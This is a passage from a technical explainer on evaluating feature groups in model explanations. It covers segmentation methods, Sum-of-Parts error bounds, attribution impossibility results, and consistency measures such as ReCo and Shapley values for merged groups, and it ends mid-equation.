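# Evaluating groups of features in model explanations: consistency, contiguity and stability

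## Feature attributions, feature groups and the three criteria

A feature attribution explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each element of the input, called a feature, a number that represents its contribution to the prediction. In a table of patient data, the features are columns such as age and blood pressure, and a doctor can read a dozen scores off a list. Images and long texts have far more features, so researchers often score them in groups, such as regions of a photograph or phrases in a document. Different ways of forming the groups can lead to different explanations of the same prediction, which raises the question of what makes a group a good unit of explanation. To answer it, Kim, You and colleagues (2024) proposed the three criteria named in the title of their paper, *Evaluating Groups of Features via Consistency, Contiguity, and Stability*.

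### Scores for pixels and words

A classifier that detects a collapsed lung might take chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. Each X-ray then has 50,176 features, and an attribution method returns a number for each one. One crude method blacks out a pixel, runs the classifier again and records how far its output for "collapsed lung" falls. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output changes with each pixel's value. Software usually displays the numbers as a heat map over the X-ray.

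A single pixel's score is not useful to a radiologist, because radiology reports refer to lungs, heart and spine. The radiologist instead looks for a warm area on the heat map and judges by eye whether it covers, for instance, the top of the left lung. Readers have to group the pixels into regions themselves, and two readers may draw the same region differently.

Text raises the same difficulty with far fewer features. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) assembled six datasets in *The FIX Benchmark* to test whether groups match the units that specialists reason with. One of their examples is a Reddit comment that opens "This was potentially the most dangerous stunt I have ever seen someone do" and closes "One minor mistake and you die." Suppose a model labels the comment as fear, and an attribution method gives 0.4 to "dangerous", 0.3 to "die" and 0.1 to "minor". The scores for "dangerous"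 and "die" are easy to accept. The score for "minor" is odd because the word is mild on its own. It is frightening here only because the minor mistake leads to death, so a reader has to put the words back together to make sense of the score.

Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the features. A single pixel or token (a word or a fragment of one) is usually too small to have a clear meaning in relation to the whole input, and an attribution is only as interpretable as the features it scores. They add that the useful features depend on the reader's field, so a surgeon and a cosmologist need different ones.

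### Groups as masks

A group is a set of features that share one score. The features don't have to be next to each other. If the features are numbered from 1 to d, a group can be written as a binary mask g, a list of d zeros and ones in which gᵢ = 1 if feature i is in the group and gᵢ = 0 otherwise. The Reddit comment has 19 words, so d = 19. Jin and colleagues list "dangerous" and "die" as one good group for it because the two words fit together in a standard psychological model of emotion. Its mask has ones at positions 6 and 19 and zeros elsewhere.

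The mask can also be used to run a model on one group alone. Multiplying the input x by the mask, element by element, keeps the features in the group and sets all others to zero. The result is usually written g ⊙ x.

A 19-word comment allows 2¹⁹ = 524,288 masks, counting the empty one. An X-ray with 50,176 pixels allows 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶. Nobody can try them all, so any explanation by groups depends on a procedure that proposes a manageable number.

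All the groups formed for one input make up a grouping. It is a partition if every feature belongs to exactly one group, in which case the masks add up to 1 at every position. Cutting the Reddit comment at the full stop yields a partition, with 13 words in one group and 6 in the other. The full set of groups that Jin and colleagues list for the comment is not a partition, because it leaves ten of the 19 words in no group. Besides "dangerous" with "die", it also pairs "potentially" with "minor" and "mistake" with "stunt", and puts "I", "someone" and "you" together, covering nine words once each.

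In an overlapping grouping, the masks add up to 2 or more for at least one feature. For chest X-rays, Jin and colleagues use 14 anatomical structures as reference groups, including the heart and the mediastinum. The heart lies inside the mediastinum, which is the space between the lungs, so one pixel can properly belong to both groups.

Whether groups can overlap affects how an explanation can be displayed. With a partition, each pixel takes the score of its one group, and the result is an ordinary heat map. With overlapping groups, a pixel may have several scores, so whoever presents the explanation has to choose a way to combine them or show the groups one at a time. The same decision comes up when rating the groups. Jin and colleagues give each feature the average rating of all the groups that cover it, or zero if none does. Overlap is still often worth the trouble. For example, "mistake"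 belongs with "minor" grammatically and with "stunt" in emotional tone, and a partition can keep only one of those pairings.

### Ways of making groups

Fixed patches are the simplest kind of group. A grid divides the image into square cells, and each cell is a group. The cells always form a partition, with the same boundaries for every image of the same size. Time series can similarly be divided into slices of equal length. The closest equivalent for text is to cut at punctuation or at the ends of sentences, though these cuts depend on the content. In many image models, a patch is also the smallest element of the input, so a patch can be a single feature in one study and a group of pixels in another.

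Quickshift and watershed segment an image by its content, without training. Both usually produce many small regions, called superpixels, which split an object into several pieces. According to *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, in the documentation of the image-processing library scikit-image, what counts as a good segmentation often depends on the application.

Quickshift represents each pixel as a point whose coordinates are its colour and position. It links each point to a nearby point in a denser region, forming chains that end at local peaks of density. Pixels whose chains end at the same peak form a group. The algorithm cuts links longer than a set limit, so lowering the limit produces more and smaller groups.

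Watershed segmentation treats an image as a landscape. In the version that *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* (2026) used for comparison, the height of each point is how sharply brightness changes there, so edges become ridges and areas of even brightness become basins. Water rises from a set of starting points, and a boundary forms where two floods meet. Quickshift clusters similar pixels, while watershed relies on edges, so the two can divide the same image quite differently.

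The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a large neural network trained to outline objects and their parts. A user marks a point or draws a box, and SAM proposes masks for what is there. To segment a whole image, software supplies a grid of points. In an example from *Region Based Representations Revisited* (2024), the software uses a 32 by 32 grid, or 1,024 prompts, and then keeps a selection of the resulting masks. A mask for a hand may sit inside a mask for the whole person, and some background may be in no mask, so the output need not be a partition.

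Clustering builds larger groups out of smaller ones. In the version Jin and colleagues tested on images, quickshift first cuts the image into segments. A neural network then describes each segment's appearance as a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm, K-means, merges segments with similar descriptions. Two patches of sky on either side of a tower can therefore become one group.

All of these procedures ignore the prediction that needs explaining. Groups can also be learned while the model is trained to produce its final answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) adds a trainable component, the group generator, to an existing classifier. The generator has several attention heads. Each head weights all the features of an input, and the 20% with the highest weights form one group, represented as a binary mask. The training data include the correct final answers but no labels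 for which features belong together. The method allows up to 20 groups per input. Because each group holds a fifth of the features, groups must overlap when there are more than five, and when all 20 are used, each feature is in four groups on average.

### The grouping, the scores and the model

Three different things can go wrong when a model's predictions are explained by groups of features. The grouping may be poor, with masks that cut across the lungs or change from one run to the next. The scores may be wrong for their groups, for example if a group gets a high score although the prediction hardly depends on it. Or the model itself may be bad, in which case a good explanation will describe it accurately but won't make it any better.

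*Sum-of-Parts* makes the division easy to see, because the system has a separate component for each. The group generator produces masks g₁ to gₘ. The original classifier h, whose weights stay frozen, makes a prediction from each masked input. A group selector assigns each group a score c between 0 and 1, and the final output is the weighted sum

f(x) = c₁·h(g₁ ⊙ x) + c₂·h(g₂ ⊙ x) + … + cₘ·h(gₘ ⊙ x).

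Suppose there are three groups, the classifier's outputs for them are 3, 1 and −2, and the scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The final output is 2.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.4, and a reader can see exactly how much of it came from each group. You et al. chose a selector that sets many scores to exactly zero, so that people have only a few groups to look at. However, the sum does not show how the classifier h got from the first group to an output of 3.

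Groupings, scores and models also require different tests. One can test a grouping without consulting any model, by comparing its masks with a radiologist's outlines. Jin and colleagues do essentially this, since their rating of a group depends only on the group, the input and the specialists' criteria. Testing the scores requires the model, because they should reflect what the model computes, a property that researchers call faithfulness. Testing the model requires correct answers to compare with its own. The image classifier that You and colleagues started from had an error rate of 0.097 on their set of photographs, and that rate does not depend on how anyone later divides each photograph into groups of features.

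Changing only the grouping can change an explanation considerably. LIME, a widely used attribution method, switches random combinations of groups off, records the model's outputs and fits a linear equation to them. The equation's coefficients are the scores. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) applied LIME to a single image classifier with several segmentations, including quickshift, watershed and one based on SAM, and got different explanations. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measured the effect on scanned documents using rank correlation, which equals 1 when two explanations put the groups in the same order of importance and is near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The choice of segmentation affected the agreement between LIME explanations more than any other factor in the study, so someone who saw only the unstable scores could have wrongly blamed LIME. Quickshift had the lowest average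 correlation, 0.432.

Scores can also differ while the groups stay fixed, because attribution methods do not all measure the same thing. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* addresses such disagreements when features are partitioned into groups such as patches. According to its abstract, faithfulness metrics are also inconsistent with one another, so there is no settled way to choose the best method.

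An explanation that reveals a problem with the model may be the most useful kind. If an X-ray classifier has learned to rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the film, a good grouping will isolate the label and a faithful method will give it a high score. In the document study, segmentations that followed the page layout similarly helped to expose shortcuts in a classifier's decisions.

The separation is clearest when the explanation comes after the prediction, as with LIME, where changing the grouping doesn't change the classifier's prediction for the whole image. *Sum-of-Parts* builds its final prediction from the groups, so badly chosen masks can make its predictions worse.

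### The proposal of Kim and colleagues

Kim, You, Shreya Havaldar and Eric Wong presented their work in 2024 in the Tiny Papers track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is for very short papers. Wong and You also worked on *Sum-of-Parts*, and all four are among the creators of the FIX benchmark. Because features were being grouped in many ways, from plain patches to segmentation by deep learning, they asked what makes some groups better than others for explanations.

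The published abstract names the three criteria without giving formulas. Informally, consistency means that results agree when they should, for example when one procedure finds groups in two very similar X-rays. Contiguity is the degree to which the features of a group lie next to one another, as they do in a single region covering the left lung but not in a thousand pixels scattered over the film. Stability means that a small, specified change, such as a little noise in the image, has little effect on the result.

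The abstract presents consistency, contiguity and stability as criteria for groups of features. Other researchers use some of the same words for scores, as when the document study calls LIME's rankings consistent or stable. To interpret a claim that an explanation is "stable", readers therefore need to know what stayed the same and what changed. Kim and colleagues report that, to their surprise, patches did better than groups from modern segmentation tools.

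## Why scores for single features can miss what a group does

Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 for any message that contains "lottery" or "jackpot", and 0 otherwise. If a message contains both words, deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1. An attribution method that removes one word at a time therefore gives both words a score of zero, even though deleting both would change the output to 0.

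A second filter outputs 1 only if a message contains both "urgent" and "transfer". If each word is a feature equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, the output is the product of the two. Adding either word to an empty message leaves the output at 0, so a method that adds one word at a time scores both words 0. Removing either word from a message that contains both drops the output from 1 to 0, so a method that removes one word at a time scores each word 1, and the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

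SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. In both filters, a word changes the output by 1 in one order and by 0 in the other, so every word gets ½. A third filter that added ½ for each word would have the same scores. You therefore can't tell from the scores what deleting one word would do, though it changes the output by 0 in the either-or filter, by 1 in the product filter and by ½ in the additive one. Scoring the pair as one group gives 1 in all three, which is correct for the two words together but doesn't distinguish the filters either.

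### Insertion and deletion error

You et al. developed a theory of such failures to motivate *Sum-of-Parts*. In this theory, an explanation consists of groups G₁ to Gₘ, each with a contribution α to the prediction. In *Sum-of-Parts*, the contributions are the terms c·h(g ⊙ x) of the weighted sum. In a per-feature explanation, each group contains one feature.

The contributions should predict what happens when features come and go. Let f* be the function to be explained and S any subset of the features. Write x_S for the input with only the features in S kept and the rest set to zero, and x_¬S for the input with the features in S set to zero. The insertion error for S is

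|f*(x_S) − f*(0) − (sum of αᵢ over all groups that lie entirely inside S)|,

and the deletion error is

|f*(x) − f*(x_¬S) − (sum of αᵢ over all groups that share a feature with S)|.

A group counts as inserted only if all its features are present, and as deleted if any of them is missing. The total error is the sum of the errors for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features.

For example, a product of features that all equal 1 has an output of 1, and removing one or more of them brings it to 0. The true drop is therefore 1 for every nonempty subset. With two features scored a and b, the three deletion errors are |1 − a|, |1 − b| and |1 − a − b|. Scores of ½ and ½ give a total error of ½ + ½ + 0 = 1, and scores of 1 and 1 give the same total, 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

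When three features each have a score of ½, each of the three single removals has an error of ½, removing any two gives no error, and removing all three gives an error of ½, so the errors add up to 2. The errors for four features with a score of ½ each are as follows.

| Features removed | Number of such subsets | True drop | Sum of scores | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 1 | ½ | 2 |
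| Two | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
| Four | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All subsets | 15 | | | 5 |

No other per-feature scores do better than 1, 2 and 5. But a single group containing all the features, with a contribution of 1, has no error. Removing any of the features affects the group, so the explanation correctly predicts a drop of 1.

### The lower bounds

To prove that no scores can do better, You and colleagues use linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Absolute values are not linear, so the program gives each subset an extra variable that must be at least the gap between the true and predicted drop, and at least the negative of that gap. Minimising the sum of these variables gives the least possible total error.

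Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, that produces lower bounds. Here a solution of the dual gives each subset a weight between −1 and 1 so that the unknown scores cancel out. For four features, we can give weight 1 to the removals of one or two features and weight −1 to the removals of three or four. Each score then appears four times with a plus and four times with a minus, which leaves only the true drops, and these add up to 4 + 6 − 4 − 1 = 5. The absolute value of a gap is never smaller than the gap times such a weight, so the total error is at least 5 whatever the scores are.

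One theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* gives this kind of bound for the deletion error of a single product. The total insertion error for a single product can be as low as 1, because an explanation that scores every feature zero is wrong only when all the features are present. The theorem on insertion therefore concerns a sum of two products that share some features. The smallest example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with all three features equal to 1. The best per-feature scores are 0, 1 and 0, which leave a total insertion error of 2 and give no credit to x₁ or x₃, although removing either one halves the output. Using the two groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, with a contribution of 1 each, reduces the error to zero.

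The theorems don't give the rate at which the bounds grow. You et al. computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features and conjectured that they grow exponentially. In their fitted curves, the growing part is multiplied by about 1.94 per added feature for deletion and 1.22 for insertion. The conjecture is easy to prove for the single product. The features are interchangeable, so equal scores are as good as any, and the best choice gives a total of C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 1, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of d, and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. The formula gives 1, 2 and 5 again, then 9 for five features and 184,755 for twenty.

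The total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of subsets. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, so the average error per subset is about 0.18, compared with 0.31 for four features. Predictions for small removals do get worse. With twenty features, the best equal scores are about 0.1 each, so they predict that removing one feature lowers the output by about 0.1, when it actually reduces the output to zero.

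You and colleagues also conclude that per-feature models cannot perform well on such functions, but this is too strong, because their definition allows a feature's coefficient to depend on the whole input. A per-feature model can use x₂ as the coefficient of x₁ and 0 as the coefficient of x₂, which gives x₁x₂ correctly for every input. Its explanation is still poor. When both features equal 1, it gives all the credit to x₁, although removing x₂ would lower the output just as much. The conclusion does hold for the predictions of stricter models that add up a separate function of each feature, because no such sum equals x₁x₂.

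### Why m groups are enough

Groups of features can explain a polynomial, which is a sum of products, with zero insertion error and zero deletion error. If the polynomial has m terms, each built on a different set of features, at most m groups are enough. Each group contains the features in one term, and its contribution is the value of that term.

This is because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. Inserting a set of features restores a term only if the set contains all of the term's features, which is exactly when the term's group counts as inserted. Deleting a set removes a term if the set contains any of the term's features, which is exactly when the group counts as deleted. You et al. prove this by induction, adding one term at a time.

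The either-or filter also fits the theorem, though less obviously. Its output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so the groups {1}, {2} and {1, 2} contribute 1, 1 and −1. Deleting "lottery" removes the first and third contributions, so the predicted drop is 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. Deleting both words removes all three, so the predicted drop is 1. The pair's contribution is negative because the second word adds nothing when the first is already present.

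Any function that depends only on which features are present can be written as a polynomial in this way, so the theorem covers every model that researchers examine by switching features on and off. But ten features can require up to 1,023 groups, one for each non-empty subset, which is too many for a readable explanation. Groups help when a few products account for most of what the model does. The theorem also shows only that good groups exist, so experiments have to test whether training finds them.

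### A different impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved another limit on single-feature scores. They study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

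The theorem concerns a user who sees a score and wants to infer what the model does near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. It shows that no test based on such scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing, because the test's worst-case true-positive and true-negative rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof takes any behaviour near the input and any score, then changes the model farther from the input until the baseline average produces that score. Two models can therefore give income the same score even though, near the input, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls.

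Bilodeau and colleagues fix a score and look for models that share it, whereas You and colleagues fix one function and look for scores that fit it. The bounds You and colleagues give in *Sum-of-Parts* hold for any per-feature scores, complete or not, as long as the reader adds them up. The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear methods, and it requires a class of models that includes certain piecewise linear functions, as classes of neural networks usually do.

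The earlier theorem, by Bilodeau and colleagues, applies to simpler models than You et al. suggest when they describe it as a statement about highly non-linear models and contrast it with their own simple products. Its counterexamples are sums of one-feature functions with a few straight pieces outside the region of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, where x is a single feature and the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For these functions, under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

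Grouping cannot solve this problem in general, because the problem arises even for a function of one feature, where there is nothing to group. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In their example, someone suspects that an X-ray classifier reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a sensitivity of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The test varies the ten pixels together, so in practice it treats the watermark as a group.

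Their experiments suggest that the worst case matters in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and checked whether one could tell from the scores what effect small changes to a feature would have. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method was close to guessing.

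### When correlated features share the credit

*Sum-of-Parts* calls features "correlated" when they are multiplied together, whereas in statistics the word means that their values tend to vary together across the data. A model can multiply the results of two independent coin flips, or simply add two columns with nearly identical values. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, argue that common importance scores mix the effects of interactions and statistical dependence with what a feature contributes by itself, and they derive a unique way to split a score into these three parts. The theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* cover only interactions, so evidence on statistical correlation has to come from data.

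Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*. A generalized additive model adds up one function per feature, sometimes with extra functions for pairs, so anyone can see what each feature contributes to a prediction. The researchers measure a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution over the training data, ignoring the sign. For a group, they add up the members' contributions, then take the average size of the sum.

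One experiment used a million generated examples with a feature x between 0 and 10, and a label of 1 whenever x plus some noise exceeded 5. Adding an exact copy of x as a second feature left the labels unchanged, but the model learned the same function for both features, each at half strength, so each had half the importance of the pair. By the same logic, ten copies would each have a tenth. The even split is a design choice of the software used in the experiment, and some other additive models assign all the importance to one copy.

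A similar pattern appears in real data. Bosschieter and colleagues used 154 features in nine groups to predict a measure of depressive symptoms for 521 adolescents over 1,396 visits. The most important single feature was emotional stability, but five of the nine groups ranked above it. The group for life events and trauma ranked highest, though only five of its features were among the top 20. It includes 12 closely related features that distinguish events by, for example, whether they were chronic or controllable. Two other methods, both based on shuffling data, also ranked this group in the top two.

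They then predicted deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement for 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A group of facts about each patient's neighbourhood, such as household income and internet access, was about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined.

These comparisons somewhat favour groups, because a group of many features can contain more information than any one of them. Only the experiment with the copy isolates the splitting of credit. The figures also describe importance across a whole dataset, not for a single prediction, but this makes no difference in the copy experiment because each function is at half strength for every example.

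Correlation can also hide importance altogether. Permutation importance, a standard measure, is the increase in a model's error when one column of the data is shuffled. When columns are correlated, it can make irrelevant ones look important. A stricter version shuffles only the part of a column that the other columns cannot predict. If two columns are nearly identical, hardly anything is left to shuffle, so both seem unimportant. The same problem arises with the either-or filter, except that here the redundancy comes from the data.

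In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2024) apply conditional permutation importance, the stricter version, to whole groups. They predict a group's columns from all the columns outside it, shuffle the part the prediction misses, and measure how much the model's error rises. Near-copies inside the group no longer mask one another, because the method shuffles them together.

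Even with the right groups, the results depend on the scoring method. One test used simulated data with 1,000 examples and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between groups ranged from 0 to 0.8. In five of the groups, one feature affected the outcome. Over 100 runs, the proposed method, based on a neural network, kept false alarms at the intended 5%. Ordinary shuffling of whole groups produced too many false alarms when the groups were strongly correlated with one another. A grouped relative of SHAP was also less accurate when correlation was high. Its average score for ranking important groups above unimportant ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from about 0.95 at low correlation to about 0.76 at high correlation.

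The same team predicted the age of 8,357 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, using 16 predefined groups of brain measurements and social data. One group has 1,485 features. Nearly all the brain groups were highly significant, and so were lifestyle and education. After the team dropped the groups that were not significant, the model's predictions were off by 2.9 years on average, not visibly worse than before.

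Despite the paper's title, the benchmark compares group methods with one another, not with single-feature scores. It shows that a careful test works for groups. The case against single-feature scores comes from the argument about near-copies and from earlier research. Citing that research, Chamma and colleagues report that correlations above 0.8 already cause serious difficulty, at least for linear models.

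Chance may also determine which of two near-copies scores higher. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that the order of importance was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the same kind of model with different random seeds. They also proved that, because equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking of such features can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. Averaging SHAP scores over many models solves the problem by treating the two features as tied, but the average no longer shows which one a particular model relied on.

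### Wrong groups and interaction scores

Not every grouping improves on single-feature scores. If the four features in the product are split into two patches of two, the least total deletion error is 3, compared with 5 for single features and 0 for the right group. With the either-or filter, putting both words into one group leaves the least deletion error at 1 and raises the least insertion error from 1 to 2, because the group counts only when both words are present, while one word is enough for the filter. If a model simply adds two features that each have a value of 1, single scores are exact, and merging the features raises the least insertion error from 0 to 2.

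Statistical groups can have similar problems. Chamma and colleagues warn that predefined groups may lead to poor conclusions if the important features are spread over all of them. Clustering features by correlation avoids the need for predefined groups, but the clusters may mix unrelated kinds of measurements and be hard to interpret. It also does not prevent missed interactions, since features that multiply in the model need not be correlated in the data.

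An explanation can also keep the single features and report their interactions separately. For two features, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. It equals 1 for the product filter, −1 for the either-or filter and 0 for the additive one, so it distinguishes three cases that SHAP could not tell apart. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) extends attribution to pairs and larger sets, on the grounds that deep networks probably contain many strong interactions. For example, in a model that answers questions about a paragraph, the match between a word in the question and a phrase in the text should appear as an interaction.

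The contributions in the theorem on m groups are interactions of this sort, as the −1 for the pair of words shows. The main difference between the two approaches is that a short list of groups omits most combinations from the start, whereas a full table of interactions includes them all and quickly becomes unmanageable. An X-ray with 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, not counting larger sets. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) therefore combines interaction scores with a method for detecting which interactions are worth scoring.

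## Consistency: what should agree with what

Outside Kim and colleagues' proposal, "consistency" can mean that explanations agree across similar inputs, across models trained for the same task, or across repeated runs of one method. It can also mean that a group's score agrees with the scores of its members. An explanation can meet one of these requirements perfectly and fail another.

Two cases help show how useful each requirement is. The first is a method that always returns the same heat map, bright in the middle and dark at the edges, regardless of the image or the model. The second is a pair of similar inputs that the model treats differently, such as two loan applicants who earn $49,999 and $50,001 when the model approves anyone who earns more than $50,000.

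### Agreement across similar inputs

It seems reasonable to ask that similar inputs get similar explanations. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, call this stability, not consistency, and measure it by adding a little noise to an input.

The fixed heat map meets the requirement perfectly because it never changes. A faithful method can't meet it for the two loan applicants. Compared with an income of zero, income contributes 1 to the approved application and 0 to the rejected one, so the method has to give income a different score for each applicant. The requirement is fair only for inputs that the model treats alike.

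Photographs add a further problem, as Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Good is your Explanation?* If one panda sits on the left of the frame and another on the right, a classifier may rely on the black fur around the eyes in both, yet the two heat maps will share no bright pixels. Two heat maps can also be bright in the same place even though the model responded to different things there. Explanations of tabular data are easier to compare because a column means the same thing in every row.

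Likewise, a test that only compares masks across images gives a perfect score to a fixed grid of patches, whether or not the patches fit what the images show.

### Agreement across models

Fel and colleagues measure relative consistency (ReCo) by comparing explanations of the same image from different models. They divide the data into five parts and train five models, each on four of the parts. For every image, they pair the one model that did not train on it with each of the other four, because two models that had both memorised the image might agree for that reason alone.

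The distance between two heat maps is one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. Fel et al. sort these distances into two sets. If both models classified the image correctly, the explanations should be close. If only one model was right, they should be far apart, on the principle that one explanation can't account for two contradictory predictions. They exclude cases in which both models were wrong.

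ReCo measures how well a single cutoff γ separates the piles. Let p(γ) be the share of both-correct cases among all distances up to γ, and q(γ) the share of one-correct cases among all distances above γ. ReCo is the largest value of

p(γ) + q(γ) − 1

that any cutoff achieves. For example, suppose the both-correct distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the one-correct distances are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.2, both distances up to the cutoff are both-correct, so p = 1. Three of the four distances above it are one-correct, so q = ¾. The result is 0.75, and no other cutoff does better. If 0.3 and 0.4 swapped piles, the separation would be complete and ReCo would be 1.

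The fixed heat map scores zero here because all its distances are zero, so no cutoff can separate the piles. MeGe, a companion measure from the same paper, is easier to game because it equals 1/(1 + the average both-correct distance), which gives the fixed heat map a perfect 1. The loan applicants are not a problem for either measure, because neither compares one applicant with another.

To test the measures, Fel and colleagues deliberately damaged their models by adding noise to up to 30% of the layers or training with up to 30% wrong labels. ReCo and MeGe both fell as the damage increased. A standard measure of faithfulness hardly changed, which makes sense, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad model.

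ReCo therefore rates the model along with the attribution method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain gradients scored 0.15 with an ordinary network and 0.81 with a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, although the two kinds of network were about equally accurate. Between the same two networks, the score for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, rose from 0.15 to 0.90. The score for Grad-CAM++, which builds its heat map from a network's internal layers, fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

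ReCo assumes that two models' heat maps should differ when only one of the models is correct, which is doubtful. One model may output "panda" because of a patch of black fur, while another outputs "bear" because of the same patch. Identical heat maps would then be faithful to both models, but ReCo would count them as inconsistent. Fel and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing heat maps of different images, since a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what the model took it for. The absolute value in the distance is also a problem, because two heat maps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders have a correlation of −1 but a distance of 0, as if they were the same.

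### Agreement across repeated runs

Some attribution methods, such as LIME, make random choices, so two runs on the same input and model can produce different scores. Dai and colleagues use "consistency" for agreement between such runs. They explain an input once, repeat the explanation five times with new random seeds, and average the distances between the first explanation and the others. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two explanations' scores for each feature.

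Suppose the first run scores three features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two reruns score them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The reruns' distances from the first run are 0.2 and 0.4, so the inconsistency is 0.3, where 0 would be perfect. The inconsistency depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling them all would double it. It also depends heavily on the first run. If five reruns agree with one another but are all at a distance of 1 from the first run, the inconsistency is 1. If four reruns agree with the first run and the fifth is at a distance of 1 from it, the inconsistency is only 0.2.

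The fixed heat map has an inconsistency of zero, as does any method without random choices, such as a plain gradient, however badly it reflects the model. So although disagreement between runs is a good reason to distrust a single run, agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. As with ReCo, the two loan applicants can have different scores without penalty, because the measure compares each applicant's scores only with those from reruns of the same application.

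Dai et al. tested whether explanations are worse for some groups of people than for others, such as for women than for men. They used six attribution methods on two types of model and three datasets, about credit, school results and reoffending. Of the 36 comparisons of run-to-run consistency, only LIME on the credit data showed a significant gap, and its inconsistency there was very low for both sexes. At the usual 5% level, 36 tests can easily produce one such result by chance. Only MAPLE, which fits a simple model around each input, often had a larger inconsistency.

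Repeated runs can also produce different groups. K-means usually starts from random centres, so it may merge the segments of one image differently each time. The third score in one run and the third score in the next then belong to different regions, so the difference between them is meaningless. A fair comparison requires matching the masks first or spreading each group's score over its individual features.

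### Agreement between a group and its members

Adding up the members' scores is the obvious way to score a group, but the total may differ from the score the group gets as a single unit.

Game theorists call SHAP's average over all orders the Shapley value, and treat the features as players joining a game. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, the value of feature i among n features is

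φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S join before i.

Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, and outputs 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the features are added in, adding the second changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding the first or third changes nothing. Each feature comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

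Merging A and B into one player leaves only two orders. If the pair joins first, it raises the output to 1 and C adds nothing. If C joins first, the output stays at 0 until the pair joins and raises it to 1. The pair therefore scores 1, while A and B scored a total of 2/3 as separate players. C's score drops from 1/3 to 0, even though neither C nor the model has changed.

The merged score uses only outputs for which the whole pair is present or the whole pair is absent, so it never considers A and C without B, a case where C's vote matters. Whether that is a flaw depends on the question. A and B together settle the vote regardless of C, so 1 is a correct score for the pair. But A and C, or B and C, would also score 1 if merged instead. If an explanation with overlapping groups showed all three scores, they would add up to 3 for an output of 1.

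In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) prefer the merged score for financial data, because the sum of the members' scores depends on how the data was recorded. In one of their artificial examples, a lender records late payments in two columns, one for delays of less than three months and one for longer delays, and income in a third. A client has no short delays and 40 long ones. In this model, either the long delays or the client's income is enough on its own to bring the predicted risk of default close to 1, so these two columns score about ½ each and the short delays score 0.

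Another lender might record the total number of late payments and the number of long delays. Both columns then contain 40, and either is enough on its own, so all three columns score about 1/3. Together, the two late-payment columns score about 2/3, up from ½, although the client and the prediction are the same. When treated as a single player, the late payments score ½ under both systems.

Adding up feature scores can even rank clients in the wrong order. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a client with three short and three long delays gets a total of 1.25 for late payments. A client with six long delays gets only 1.00, although the model treats long delays as more serious. The merged score is about 1.00 for both, so it avoids the reversal but barely distinguishes the two clients.

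The source of the conflict is easiest to see when the vote is written as a sum of products,

ab + ac + bc − 2abc,

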